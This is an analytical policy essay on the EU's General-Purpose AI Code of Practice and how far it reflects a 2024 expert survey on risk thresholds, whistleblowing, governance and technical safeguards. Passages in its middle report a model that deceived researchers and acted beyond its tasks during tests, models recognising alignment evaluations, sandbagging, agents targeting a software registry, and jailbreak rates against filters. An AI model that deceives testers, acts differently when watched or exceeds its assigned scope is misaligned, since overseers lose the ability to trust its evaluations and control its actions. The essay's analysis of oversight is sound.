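These averages probably overstate the support for thresholds in general. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never explicitly asked whether thresholds were an appropriate tool and may have implied that they were. Some participants questioned this in their comments. Many also agreed that it was still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and nobody can set a good capability threshold without knowing that.

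### How the Code decides whether a risk is acceptable

In the full assessment that the Code requires before release, the company works through the following steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists the systemic risks that its model could pose, drawing on sources such as past incidents and near misses. The list must include CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could come about.
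2. **Gather background information.** This can include research literature, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts or members of the public.
3. **Test the model.** The company runs evaluations suited to each risk, including open-ended ones.
4. **Estimate the risk.** Using the scenarios and test results, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of numbers or just a label such as "moderate".
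5. **Compare the result with its criteria.** The company checks each risk, and the overall risk, against criteria in its Safety and Security Framework, and adds a safety margin for errors and later changes.
6. **Decide.** If the risks are acceptable, the company may proceed. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and go through the process again.

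For the four risks that every company must consider, the criteria must include "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. Suppose a company defines three tiers for biological risk. At the first, a model can explain textbook biology. At the second, it can help a trained biologist rescue a failed experiment, and at the third, it can guide a novice through the whole process. A new model scores just below the third tier. Testers may have missed some of its abilities, and later improvements could add more, so the company might apply the safety margin and treat the model as if it had reached the third tier. The company would then need the safeguards that its Framework prescribes for that tier.

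For other risks, such as discrimination, a company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This partly addresses the concern of experts who thought thresholds were hard to define for bias. Companies don't have this option for harmful manipulation, the listed risk closest to the experts' worries about democracy. They have to define measurable capability tiers for it, although many of its effects depend on who uses the model and how.

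The Code does not require a full assessment before training. The lighter tests during development happen at trigger points, which companies might define by time or by compute used. Companies must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can use ranges and probabilities in these forecasts, and they must explain the uncertainties.

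### Who sets the tiers

The survey's respondents rated red lines set by a third party, whereas under the Code each provider defines and justifies its own tiers. Reaching a tier also does not by itself require a halt. A company has to describe the safeguards that each tier calls for, so the tiers are capability thresholds in the terms of the 166-expert survey. The process does not require a company to name a capability that it would refuse to release under any safeguards. The agreement rates for intolerable risk thresholds are therefore weak evidence of how well the Code's version will work.

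Making companies commit themselves still has some value. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that they must now decide in advance which capability levels would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. However, a company can revise its Framework, and may have until two weeks before a model goes on the market to confirm it. A company could raise a tier that its new model was about to reach, though it would have to record how and why.

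The AI Office can see such changes because it receives the unredacted Framework, and any update, within five business days of confirmation. A company need not submit the Model Report until the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the company provides an interim version with its main reasons. The AI Office can therefore challenge a company's judgement, but it does not approve models in advance.

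To do this well, the AI Office needs staff who can tell a strict risk tier from a lenient one. The chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff and to bring its pay and recruitment of technical experts closer to those of the UK's AI Security Institute. The unit also lacks a common standard for judging tiers. In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work towards a "gold standard" for risk tiers, but concluded that a complete one would need further work. It recommended numerical tiers where possible, because they make clear how a dangerous capability relates to the expected harm. METR (2025) has published a free template for company frameworks, based mainly on the Code. The template helps companies cover the same topics, but they can still set very different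 limits.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement, especially in working without human help.

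OpenAI cancelled the launch after an internal assessment, even though the market was crowded. This is evidence against the view that companies will never hold back a model under competition.

But this is only one case, and OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna just a week before, so it had other new models to sell, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling a launch is also a smaller step than halting development, which the survey's definition included. And outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model crossed a limit that OpenAI had fixed beforehand or whether managers disliked the results. The difference matters because a company that makes the right decision at its own discretion may decide differently when it has more to lose.

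### Models that suspect a test

Decisions about release or stopping rely on tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

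Suspicion is not misbehaviour, and a model that suspects a test may act just as it would otherwise. The trouble is that testers can no longer take this for granted. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will observe misbehaviour in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

of cases. If the same model suspects a test in only a tenth of its ordinary work, the rate there will be

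0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.1%

which is more than six times as high. These figures are invented, but they show how a model could pass a test honestly run by a careful company and still be unsafe. The testers could look separately at the cases where the model showed no suspicion. In 1,000 runs, though, there would be only about 40 of them, with perhaps four incidents, and those 40 might be unusual in other ways.

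A related problem is that a model could deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code's safety margin is supposed to allow for tests that underestimate a model, but no one knows how large the margin needs to be. Monitoring after release may give a better picture of how a model behaves in ordinary use, but by then the public is already exposed to it.

Bad results in pre-release tests are more trustworthy than good ones, because a model that deceives its testers when it has reason to think they are watching is unlikely to behave better when it thinks they are not. OpenAI could therefore be fairly confident in its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, while a company whose model passes the same tests has much weaker grounds for releasing it.

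## Whistleblower protection and risk management inside companies

A company's staff may know that a team cut a safety test short to meet a launch date, even if the published results look fine. Two measures in the 2024 survey depend on such insiders. Whistleblower protections make it safer for staff to report problems, and "risk-focused governance structures" make particular managers and board members responsible for risk. Agreement that these measures would work ranged from 66% to 75% for whistleblower protections and from 59% to 79% for governance structures. The final Code has a full commitment on governance but mentions whistleblower protection only among examples of a healthy company culture.

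### Why the experts valued whistleblowers

Besides protecting staff who report concerns, companies would avoid restrictive non-disparagement agreements, in which staff promise not to criticise their employer. These agreements were in the news at the time of the survey. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign one. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

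Agreement varied unusually little across the four risks. The gap between the highest and lowest was nine percentage points, or about seven of the 76 respondents, compared with at least 20 points for governance structures and incident reporting. This is probably because whistleblowing isn't tied to one kind of danger. An employee can report work on nerve agents or political manipulation, whereas a filter has to detect harmful requests, which is easier for nerve agents.

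The experts' comments varied more than their ratings. Some experts expected the protections to help most with bias, discrimination and misinformation. Several expected less benefit for democratic processes and critical sectors, where problems may be more diffuse or harder to identify. Misinformation is one of the main ways a model could harm democratic processes, so these experts probably disagreed.

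Multiple experts thought protected whistleblowers would reveal problems sooner. Uuk and colleagues add that insiders can notice risks that formal assessments miss. Employees attend the meetings where managers discuss a model's flaws, while an outside evaluator may have a few weeks with the model.

Even a modest increase in people's willingness to speak can matter if several people know about a problem. Suppose that ten employees know, and that each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

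1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If better protection raised each person's chance to 10%, the total would rise to

1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 65%

These invented figures assume that the ten people decide independently, which is optimistic. If the company forces out the first person who speaks up, the other nine may well keep quiet.

Several experts were doubtful, pointing out that employers in other industries had retaliated against whistleblowers. Others worried about trade secrets, since an employee may be unable to explain why a model is dangerous without revealing how the company trained it. Individual experts also wanted protection for contractors and outside evaluators, and secure channels so that a report about, for example, a model's knowledge of pathogens would not spread dangerous information.

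### From a commitment to an example

Whistleblower protections were already in the first draft of the Code, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, went into the most detail. It had a separate commitment for companies with more than 50 employees, based on the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, a 2019 law that protects people who report breaches of EU law. These companies would:

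- set up secure and confidential channels for written and spoken reports
- have an impartial person or department acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months
- explain how to report inside the company and to the authorities
- protect whistleblowers from dismissal, demotion, harassment and other retaliation

The draft also proposed six performance indicators, including anonymous reporting channels, yearly awareness activities and records of how quickly the company responded. The chairs explained that many stakeholders had wanted the Code to repeat the Directive's main obligations.

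The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, dropped most of this detail. In a single sentence, it committed companies to not retaliating against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to telling workers once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such information.

The final Code has no separate commitment on whistleblowing. Under Measure 8.3, signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture", and the measure lists seven examples of indicators. Two of them concern whistleblowers:

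- The company informs workers every year of its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who publishes information about systemic risks or gives it to the authorities, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

The final Code is weaker than the earlier drafts. Firing an employee for contacting the AI Office would have directly broken the third draft's commitment. Under the final Code, the AI Office would have to argue that the firing showed a failure to promote a healthy risk culture, and the company could point to good results on other indicators.

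The wording became broader in some respects, but only in an example. The third draft protected "any worker", while the final example covers anyone who obtained the information through work for the company, which should include contractors. The example also counts poor performance reviews and a hostile work environment as retaliation.

A likely reason for the change is that the Directive already applied to the AI Act, so a commitment in the Code might have seemed redundant. However, in their statement on the final text, which the European Commission published in July 2025, the chairs named whistleblower protection as a gap in EU law. They recommended a dedicated AI Office channel that would allow anonymous reports and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including response deadlines.

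### How EU whistleblower law applies to AI companies

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblowing Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. This protection covers people whether or not their company has signed the Code.

A guide to the Directive by Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative lists contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers among the people the Directive protects. Whistleblowers can report inside the company or to a national authority, and can go public in some situations, such as when there is an urgent public interest. The Directive also addresses the experts' concern about trade secrets. It protects people who disclose confidential information if they have reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach, and an employment contract cannot waive this protection.

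The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, among others, can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report anonymously in any official EU language. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Anonymity is useful because retaliation can be hard to prove, though in a small team the content of a report may identify its author.

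The channel opened about eight months before the legal protection began. The Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation only since 2 August 2026, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) noted at the launch. Before that date, people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report also lacked protection, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative pointed out that some insiders might already have protection if the problem also fell under another EU law that the Directive covers.

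This delay could have mattered in the RubyGems case. An OpenAI employee who learned in May 2026 that the company's agents had targeted the software registry could have told the AI Office anonymously. But the Directive might not have helped if the company had identified and punished that person.

The law protects people who report breaches, but a dangerous model is not always evidence of a breach. If a researcher believes that the company has followed its Safety and Security Framework but that the Framework is far too lenient, it may be hard to say which rule the company has broken. The non-retaliation example in the Code would fit this case better because it covers information about systemic risks whether or not anyone has broken the law.

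Many of the people who build the leading models work in the United States and may be unable to rely on European employment protections. The AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that American insiders may be protected under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that included whistleblower protections, but in 2025 signed SB 53, a narrower law that protects certain safety staff at large AI developers.

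### Whether internal governance can be a priority

The survey's governance package includes board risk committees and internal audit teams. It follows the practices of "high-reliability organisations", such as nuclear power plants, which have to avoid accidents while doing dangerous work.

Many experts viewed the package positively, and several called it a necessary foundation that might not be enough by itself. They thought its quality would vary greatly between companies, and some feared bureaucracy, slower innovation or a false sense of security. One expert said that financial companies had often gamed such structures or found them ineffective. Another wanted oversight boards to be independent and able to report outside the company.

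From the ratings and the preferred combinations of ten, Uuk and colleagues drew up a list of eight priority measures, with governance structures in fifth place. In their discussion, however, they describe measures that rely solely on a company's internal processes, including governance structures, as less effective "unless they included independent oversight". Governance structures still made the list because they met its two requirements, more than 50% agreement for each risk and a place in more than 40% of the experts' preferred combinations. Their highest agreement rate was well below the 91% for incident reporting and the 87% for independent audits.

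However, the ratings only partly support the claim about independent oversight. Agreement on governance structures never fell below 59%, while agreement on red lines set by a third party, which are also on the priority list, fell to 51%. The experts also did not rate governance with and without independent oversight separately, so the condition must come mainly from their written comments. It is unclear how many of the 76 experts shared it.

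The survey assumed a competent regulator, so the ratings reflect some outside oversight and don't show how well a risk committee would work without it. The priority list would have been clearer if it had recommended governance structures together with independent oversight, because a regulator who reads only the list could easily miss this assumption.

### The four responsibilities in the Code

The second draft suggested that large companies appoint a chief risk officer, set up a risk or audit committee on the board, and have an internal audit team report directly to that committee. Some stakeholders found this too prescriptive, partly because they read the suggested indicators as compulsory. The third draft defined four responsibilities and let companies choose between a sample allocation of them and an existing standard, such as the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors,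 which separates the people who take risks from those who monitor the risks and those who audit the whole process. An expert in the survey had recommended much the same approach.

Commitment 8 of the final Code keeps the four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets them in the light of the Code's wording, its purpose and related law, and compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. They are:

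- **Oversight:** supervising how the company manages systemic risk
- **Ownership:** managing the risks that arise from one's own part of the business
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the owners manage risk, checking their work and conducting risk assessments
- **Assurance:** telling the board, or another independent body, whether the whole system is adequate

The report sets implementation priorities for each part of Commitment 8, but it focuses on allocating responsibilities, which it identifies as the part most in need of clarification. It provides a detailed checklist for this part only. A provider also has good reason to start there, because the Code's rules on resources and risk culture concern the people who hold these responsibilities, and the provider must first decide who they are. It must also describe the allocation in its Framework.

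Suppose a company with 2,000 employees is about to release a model that scored just below its threshold for strict biological safeguards. It could allocate the responsibilities as follows:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they do about the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of Research and Head of Product, with a manager for biology under them | Manage the biological risk and add safeguards where necessary |
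| Support and monitoring | Chief Risk Officer | Assess the risk and check that the owners follow the Framework |
| Assurance | Head of Internal Audit | Examine whether the assessment process was sound and report to the board |
| Oversight | Risk committee of the board | Question the managers and supervise the process |

The Head of Product wants to launch in three weeks with the existing safeguards. The Chief Risk Officer finds that the testers allowed no margin for error and recommends treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Internal Audit then discovers that the biology team skipped a test the Framework requires, and tells the risk committee. The committee asks the managers to explain why the launch should go ahead.

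The Chief Risk Officer in this example cannot also run research or product development, because the Code requires large companies to separate these roles. Otherwise the same person could set the launch date and judge whether the model was safe enough to launch by then. The Code also requires companies to give everyone responsible for managing risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, for instance, the Chief Risk Officer could not repeat a test whose result was in doubt.

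In smaller companies, one board member can take on oversight, and the board can provide assurance itself by periodically reviewing how the company manages risk.

The final Code is less strict about independence than the third draft. In the draft's model allocation, the internal audit team had to be organisationally independent of management and follow the best practices of its profession. The final version requires only that internal assurance be "appropriate", with external assurance where appropriate. Everyone in the table could therefore work for the company or sit on its board, which only weakly meets the experts' call for independent oversight. The AI Office receives the Framework and can see who holds each responsibility, but it can't tell from the document whether managers listen to the Chief Risk Officer.

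The Code also doesn't give the Chief Risk Officer a veto over the launch. If the risk committee sides with the Head of Product, the Chief Risk Officer can still report the skipped test to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the Directive has prohibited retaliation for such a report if the Chief Risk Officer has reasonable grounds to believe that the company is breaching the AI Act.

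## Technical safeguards, model security and customer checks

Input and output filtering is the only technical safeguard among the 2024 survey's eight priority measures. The experts were split or doubtful about most other ways of making a model safer, protecting it from theft or checking who uses it. Several warned against relying too heavily on particular technical fixes. The final Code nevertheless has one commitment on safety mitigations and another on security. It also requires reports that resemble safety cases, which weren't among the eight priority measures either.

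### Filtering prompts and answers

A filter is often a separate, smaller model that reads what the user types and what the main model writes back. If either looks dangerous, the company can block the answer or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. Uuk and colleagues' examples of dangerous output are code that appears to be malware and the genome sequences of viruses.

Multiple experts thought filters could work for CBRN risks and cybersecurity because a company can define the harmful content fairly clearly. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous whoever reads them. Many experts were sceptical about filtering for risks such as bias and election manipulation. Bias may show up only when someone compares many decisions, and a fake grassroots campaign could distort an election with 100,000 personalised messages that would each be ordinary politics on their own.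 A filter that checks one conversation at a time will miss both patterns. Agreement ranged from 51% to 84% across the four categories.

Even for weapons, some expected filters to stop average users more reliably than determined attackers. They also raised concerns about privacy and about overzealous filters that block legitimate work. Errors matter a great deal because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose that users have 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag

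95 + 0.001 × 100,000,000 ≈ 100,000

conversations a day, and only about one in a thousand of them would be dangerous. If the company blocks them all, it will mostly block students, doctors and security researchers. The flags become more useful when the company looks for patterns over time, as several experts recommended. An account that triggers the filter 20 times in a week deserves more attention than one that triggers it once.

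Research since the survey supports the experts' mixed view. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested filters trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, although running the model took about 24% more computing power. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack the system, four people got through every stage of the challenge.

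The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also found that the time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse had risen from minutes to hours between generations of models. Filters seem to make misuse slower and harder but not impossible, roughly as the experts expected.

### Changing what a model does and knows

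Harmlessness training changes how the model itself responds. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. The model learns, for example, to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions and to avoid insulting stereotypes.

The experts' comments on this measure were almost the reverse of those on filtering. Multiple experts thought it could help with bias, discrimination and harmful language, which come up in everyday use, but less with CBRN risks or attacks on infrastructure. Several described it as a "mask" that changes the model's behaviour but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. It would probably stop a curious teenager, but a determined attacker may get past it. Some also asked who should define harm, since cultures disagree about it.

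Experts made similar comments about training a model to resist jailbreaks, which the survey listed separately as adversarial robustness. Multiple experts considered it good practice, but some doubted that current methods would withstand skilled attackers. The model may learn to resist only the attacks used in training, so the company has to keep updating it.

Data curation aims to remove high-risk material before the model learns from it. Multiple experts thought it could reduce bias, and several thought filtering out specialised texts could help with CBRN risks. Several pointed out that developers would have to check a large amount of data, and that much scientific information has both good and bad uses. For example, a paper on how a virus infects cells could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Some also expected that a capable model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

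O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data curation in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training fairly small language models on data from which they had removed texts relevant to biological weapons. This left the models with much less knowledge of the subject without reducing their performance on unrelated tasks. The models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge much better than models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in a document they processed.

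These results are more encouraging than many of the experts' comments, at least for biology. However, a much larger model may be better at filling the gaps by reasoning, and many current models can search the web. In August 2024, one respondent predicted that careful curation would work better for models of the following two years than for more advanced ones. Those two years are now over, but the experiment on small models doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

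Multiple experts were sceptical of unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model. They considered the techniques immature and feared that people could restore removed capabilities, especially in models that anyone can download and modify. Knowledge in a model is also interconnected, so removing knowledge of dangerous viruses may damage knowledge of ordinary ones. For bias, there is no separate body of knowledge to remove. About 8% of respondents marked unlearning as not feasible, the second-highest share for any measure.

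### Checking who the customer is

The survey's know-your-customer measure resembles the identity checks banks make before opening an account. It would cover users who produce very large amounts of output and those who want access to especially risky models. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) sorted 831 measures from 13 frameworks, including the survey and the Code's third draft, and classed this kind of verification as an operational process rather than a technical safeguard.

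Multiple experts thought identity checks could reduce deliberate misuse by less sophisticated people. But a hostile government can give its agents false identities, and someone who runs a downloaded model faces no check. The checks also don't help when a customer causes harm by accident. Experts also feared that checks would violate privacy, exclude some groups of users and hinder legitimate research. About 9% considered the checks infeasible, a higher share than for any other measure.

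The experts were more favourable to a ban on high-stakes applications, which Uuk and colleagues described as requiring know-your-customer procedures. The ban ranked higher in the experts' preferred combinations of measures than in their individual ratings. A company can hardly enforce such a ban if an excluded customer can return under another name. In the 2024 pilot, one participant dismissed access limits for known misusers because it was "too easy to open new accounts".

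Identity checks have since become important for another reason. A filter strict enough to stop a novice from growing a virus may also block a vaccine researcher, so a company may want to offer verified scientists a version with fewer restrictions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, recommends such "trusted-access programs" as models become more scientifically capable. If companies relax restrictions for these users, GovAI wants them to add other forms of oversight to compensate. This makes sense because an impostor who passes the identity check would face fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer.

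### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters or customer checks. Multiple experts considered advanced information security good practice against all four risks, and several stressed its importance against malicious actors, including states. One expert called it a "no-brainer", while another called it a "bare minimum" that nobody could object to but that wouldn't do much for AI safety.

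Some of the doubts were about how much a thief would gain, since stealing a model achieves little if equally capable ones are free to download. One expert thought that weaker public models might already be good enough for spreading misinformation, and another thought that bias mostly comes from improper use of legally obtained models.

In the final Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available. The commitment also ends once a company publishes the model's weights. It therefore doesn't force open models to close, a requirement one respondent had strongly opposed.

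For models that are not exempt, the company must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The Code doesn't name hostile states, so a company that doesn't expect an attack by one could set a lower goal than some of the experts had in mind.

The Code is much more detailed about security than about safety. Among other things, companies must:

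- keep a register of every device and location where they store the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, as appropriate
- check at least every six months who and what has access to them
- carry out background checks on people who could read or change them
- run models in isolated environments to reduce the risk that they copy themselves elsewhere
- check training data for signs of tampering

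A company can replace a listed protection with one that serves the same purpose, and can introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. The Code also includes bug bounties, another measure from the survey, but only for finding security flaws in systems open to the public. The survey's version also included rewards for reporting dangerous capabilities.

### Why the Code includes measures with lower ratings

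The drafters had little choice about including security measures, because Article 55 already required adequate cybersecurity. It also makes sense to require some measures that experts consider weak, because some measures matter mainly by keeping others from failing. The expert ratings may not reflect this, since the survey asked about the effect of each measure without saying which other safeguards were in place.

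Suppose that a share *s* of would-be attackers can get hold of the weights, and that filters stop a share *f* of the others. If stolen models have no working filters, the share of attackers who succeed in getting help is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *f*)

With invented figures, this gives:

| Safeguards | *s* | *f* | Attackers who get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Strong security only | 2% | 0% | 100% |
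| Filters only | 50% | 90% | 55% |
| Both | 2% | 90% | about 12% |

In this example, weight security alone doesn't reduce the share of attackers who succeed, because they can ask the model for help. But when the company already has filters, adding weight security cuts that share from 55% to about 12%. So an expert could reasonably call weight security a bare minimum and still want the law to require it.

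Rules also differ from recommendations in purpose. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice". A minimum standard should include obvious precautions, even if the best companies already take them, because a less careful competitor might not. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with leading companies' existing voluntary practices. Where a practice already exists, a rule costs careful companies little and makes it harder for others to save money by skipping it.

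The Code gives companies much more freedom over safety mitigations than over security. They must choose appropriate ones that are robust enough against deliberate attacks, taking into account how they release the model. The Code lists examples, four of which correspond to measures in the survey:

| Measure in the survey | Example in the final Code |
|---|---|
| Data curation | Filtering and cleaning training data |
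| Input and output filtering | Monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs |
| Harmlessness training | Training the model to refuse certain requests |
| Staged deployment and identity checks | Limiting access to vetted users at first, or widening it gradually |

No company has to use every item on the Code's list. The Code's example of data curation is rather different from what the survey's respondents discussed. It concerns data that might cause a model to behave in undesirable ways, such as giving a misleading account of its own reasoning, and doesn't mention texts about weapons. Unlearning isn't on the list, though a company could presumably use it under "other emerging safety mitigations". This seems a sensible way to treat an immature technique. Under the Code, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, so the AI Office could expect more of companies as the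 methods improve.

Capability restrictions, such as limits on long autonomous tasks or web browsing, do not appear among the examples either. Multiple experts thought these restrictions could be effective against CBRN and infrastructure risks, but several doubted that companies would accept limits on such valuable capabilities. That doubt looks justified now that companies sell agents that browse the web and work for hours without help.

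### Model Reports and safety cases

A company that combines several safeguards still has to show that together they are enough. In a safety case for biological risk, it might argue, with evidence for each claim, that its filters stop most novices, that it quickly bans people who keep trying, that only verified scientists get the less restricted version, and that nobody can steal the model's weights. If someone later finds a way around the filters, the company and the regulator can see which part of the argument has failed and whether the rest still holds.

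Several experts thought that sharing safety cases with a regulator would improve transparency and accountability, though the exact description of the measure they saw is uncertain. As with filters, several expected more benefit for concrete dangers such as CBRN than for effects on democracy. Some feared a "box-checking exercise", and several thought companies would hide weak points by calling them proprietary. A couple suggested combining safety cases with outside audits.

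The final Code doesn't use the term "safety case" for its Model Reports, but much of the required content is similar. A company must:

- justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins
- describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold
- compare the risks with safeguards in place to those of the model at its full capability
- describe each safety mitigation and its limitations

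The second item is especially useful because the company has to state in advance which conditions would prove it wrong. If one of them occurs, the company must update the report. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months, even if none of them occurs.

The Code also limits the secrecy that the experts feared. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. But a long report could still contain a weak argument, because the Code doesn't require the step-by-step links between claims and evidence that make a safety case easy to check, or specify how strong the evidence must be.

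### What is missing for biological risk

The experts expected technical safeguards to work best against well-defined dangers such as biological misuse. Even for biological misuse, regulators have trouble telling how well the safeguards work. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that current rules leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report these risks, and identifies three resulting problems.

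Companies test their safeguards with different methods and baselines and report the results in different formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare them. If one company reports that its filters block 99% of dangerous requests and another reports 90%, the second may still have the better filters if it hired skilled attackers to test them while the first used only simple questions. The Code requires companies to test their safeguards under attack, and to test them more thoroughly the more their case for release relies on them, but it doesn't prescribe a common test. In its June report, GovAI proposed shared benchmarks that would also measure how often filters block harmless requests. Without that second measure, a company could get a perfect score by blocking every request about biology.

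Evaluations have also focused on the standard public version of a model and covered versions for trusted users less consistently. A company could therefore report good results for its public chatbot while verified customers use the same model with weaker filters. GovAI recommends evaluating the biological risks of trusted access specifically.

The third problem is that the AI Office has limited insight into what companies do when they discover a new biological danger, whether before or after a model's release. GovAI wants companies to establish procedures for monitoring, escalating and reporting such findings, and to link each capability threshold to a named response. The Code already requires a description of the safeguards needed at each risk tier, but only a "high-level" one. A company might meet that requirement by writing "stronger filtering", without specifying what it would change.

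GovAI makes nine recommendations. Companies could adopt some of them under the current Code, while others depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

The AI Office is also acquiring its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations as part of a consortium led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. GovAI is also a member, so it has a stake in how the EU tests these models. Having its own evaluations would make the office less dependent on each company's choice of tests when judging how dangerous a model is. To judge the safeguards as well, it would need to test the versions that customers use, including those for trusted users.

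## Did the survey shape the Code?

No known public document shows that the drafters of the Code used the 2024 survey. A few people took part in both, and the Code includes many of the survey's measures in some form. But the same measures were already in the AI Act and in international agreements, so the drafters could have found them without reading the survey.

### What the drafts cite

The chairs did not mention the survey in the list of sources at the end of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They listed existing best practices, nearly 430 consultation submissions, responses from a workshop with providers, several international agreements and, "most importantly, the AI Act itself". The systemic-risk part of the second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, does not cite the survey either. The chairs, the AI Office and the Commission have not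 credited it in any known statement, and there is no clear record of whether the Future of Life Institute, where three of the six authors worked, sent the drafters its results.

The missing citation is only weak evidence that the survey had no influence, because the drafts cite very little research. The chairs said that "the evolving literature on AI governance" had informed them, which could cover the survey and hundreds of other works.

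However, the drafters often named a source when they took something specific from it. In the second draft, they defined the required level of security with a benchmark from RAND, an American research organisation. They took the idea of a chief risk officer from the Institute of Internal Auditors, and they justified a rule on disclosing outside input by citing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The survey would have been an obvious source to cite for outside testing, since companies were contesting that measure and the experts had strongly favoured it.

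Uuk and colleagues describe their research as contributing directly to EU guidance. They wrote this before they could know what the drafters would do with the results, so the description reflects what they hoped for.

### People with a role in both

Three of the Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs had some connection with the survey:

| Person | Connection with the survey | Role in drafting the Code |
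|---|---|---|
| Rishi Bommasani | Co-author | Vice-chair of Working Group 1, on transparency and copyright |
| Marta Ziosi | Respondent | Vice-chair of Working Group 2, on risk assessment |
| Markus Anderljung | Reviewer thanked in the paper | Vice-chair of Working Group 4, on governance |

All three are on the lists of vice-chairs in the first, second and third drafts.

Bommasani has the closest connection to the survey but had the least to do with systemic risk in the Code. His group wrote rules on documentation and copyright, while the other three groups wrote the measures the survey covered. According to a footnote in the paper, the research came before his work on the Code and was unrelated to it. This is plausible, since the experts answered in August 2024 and the chairs began work in October. But the separation was not complete, because the four groups worked closely together.

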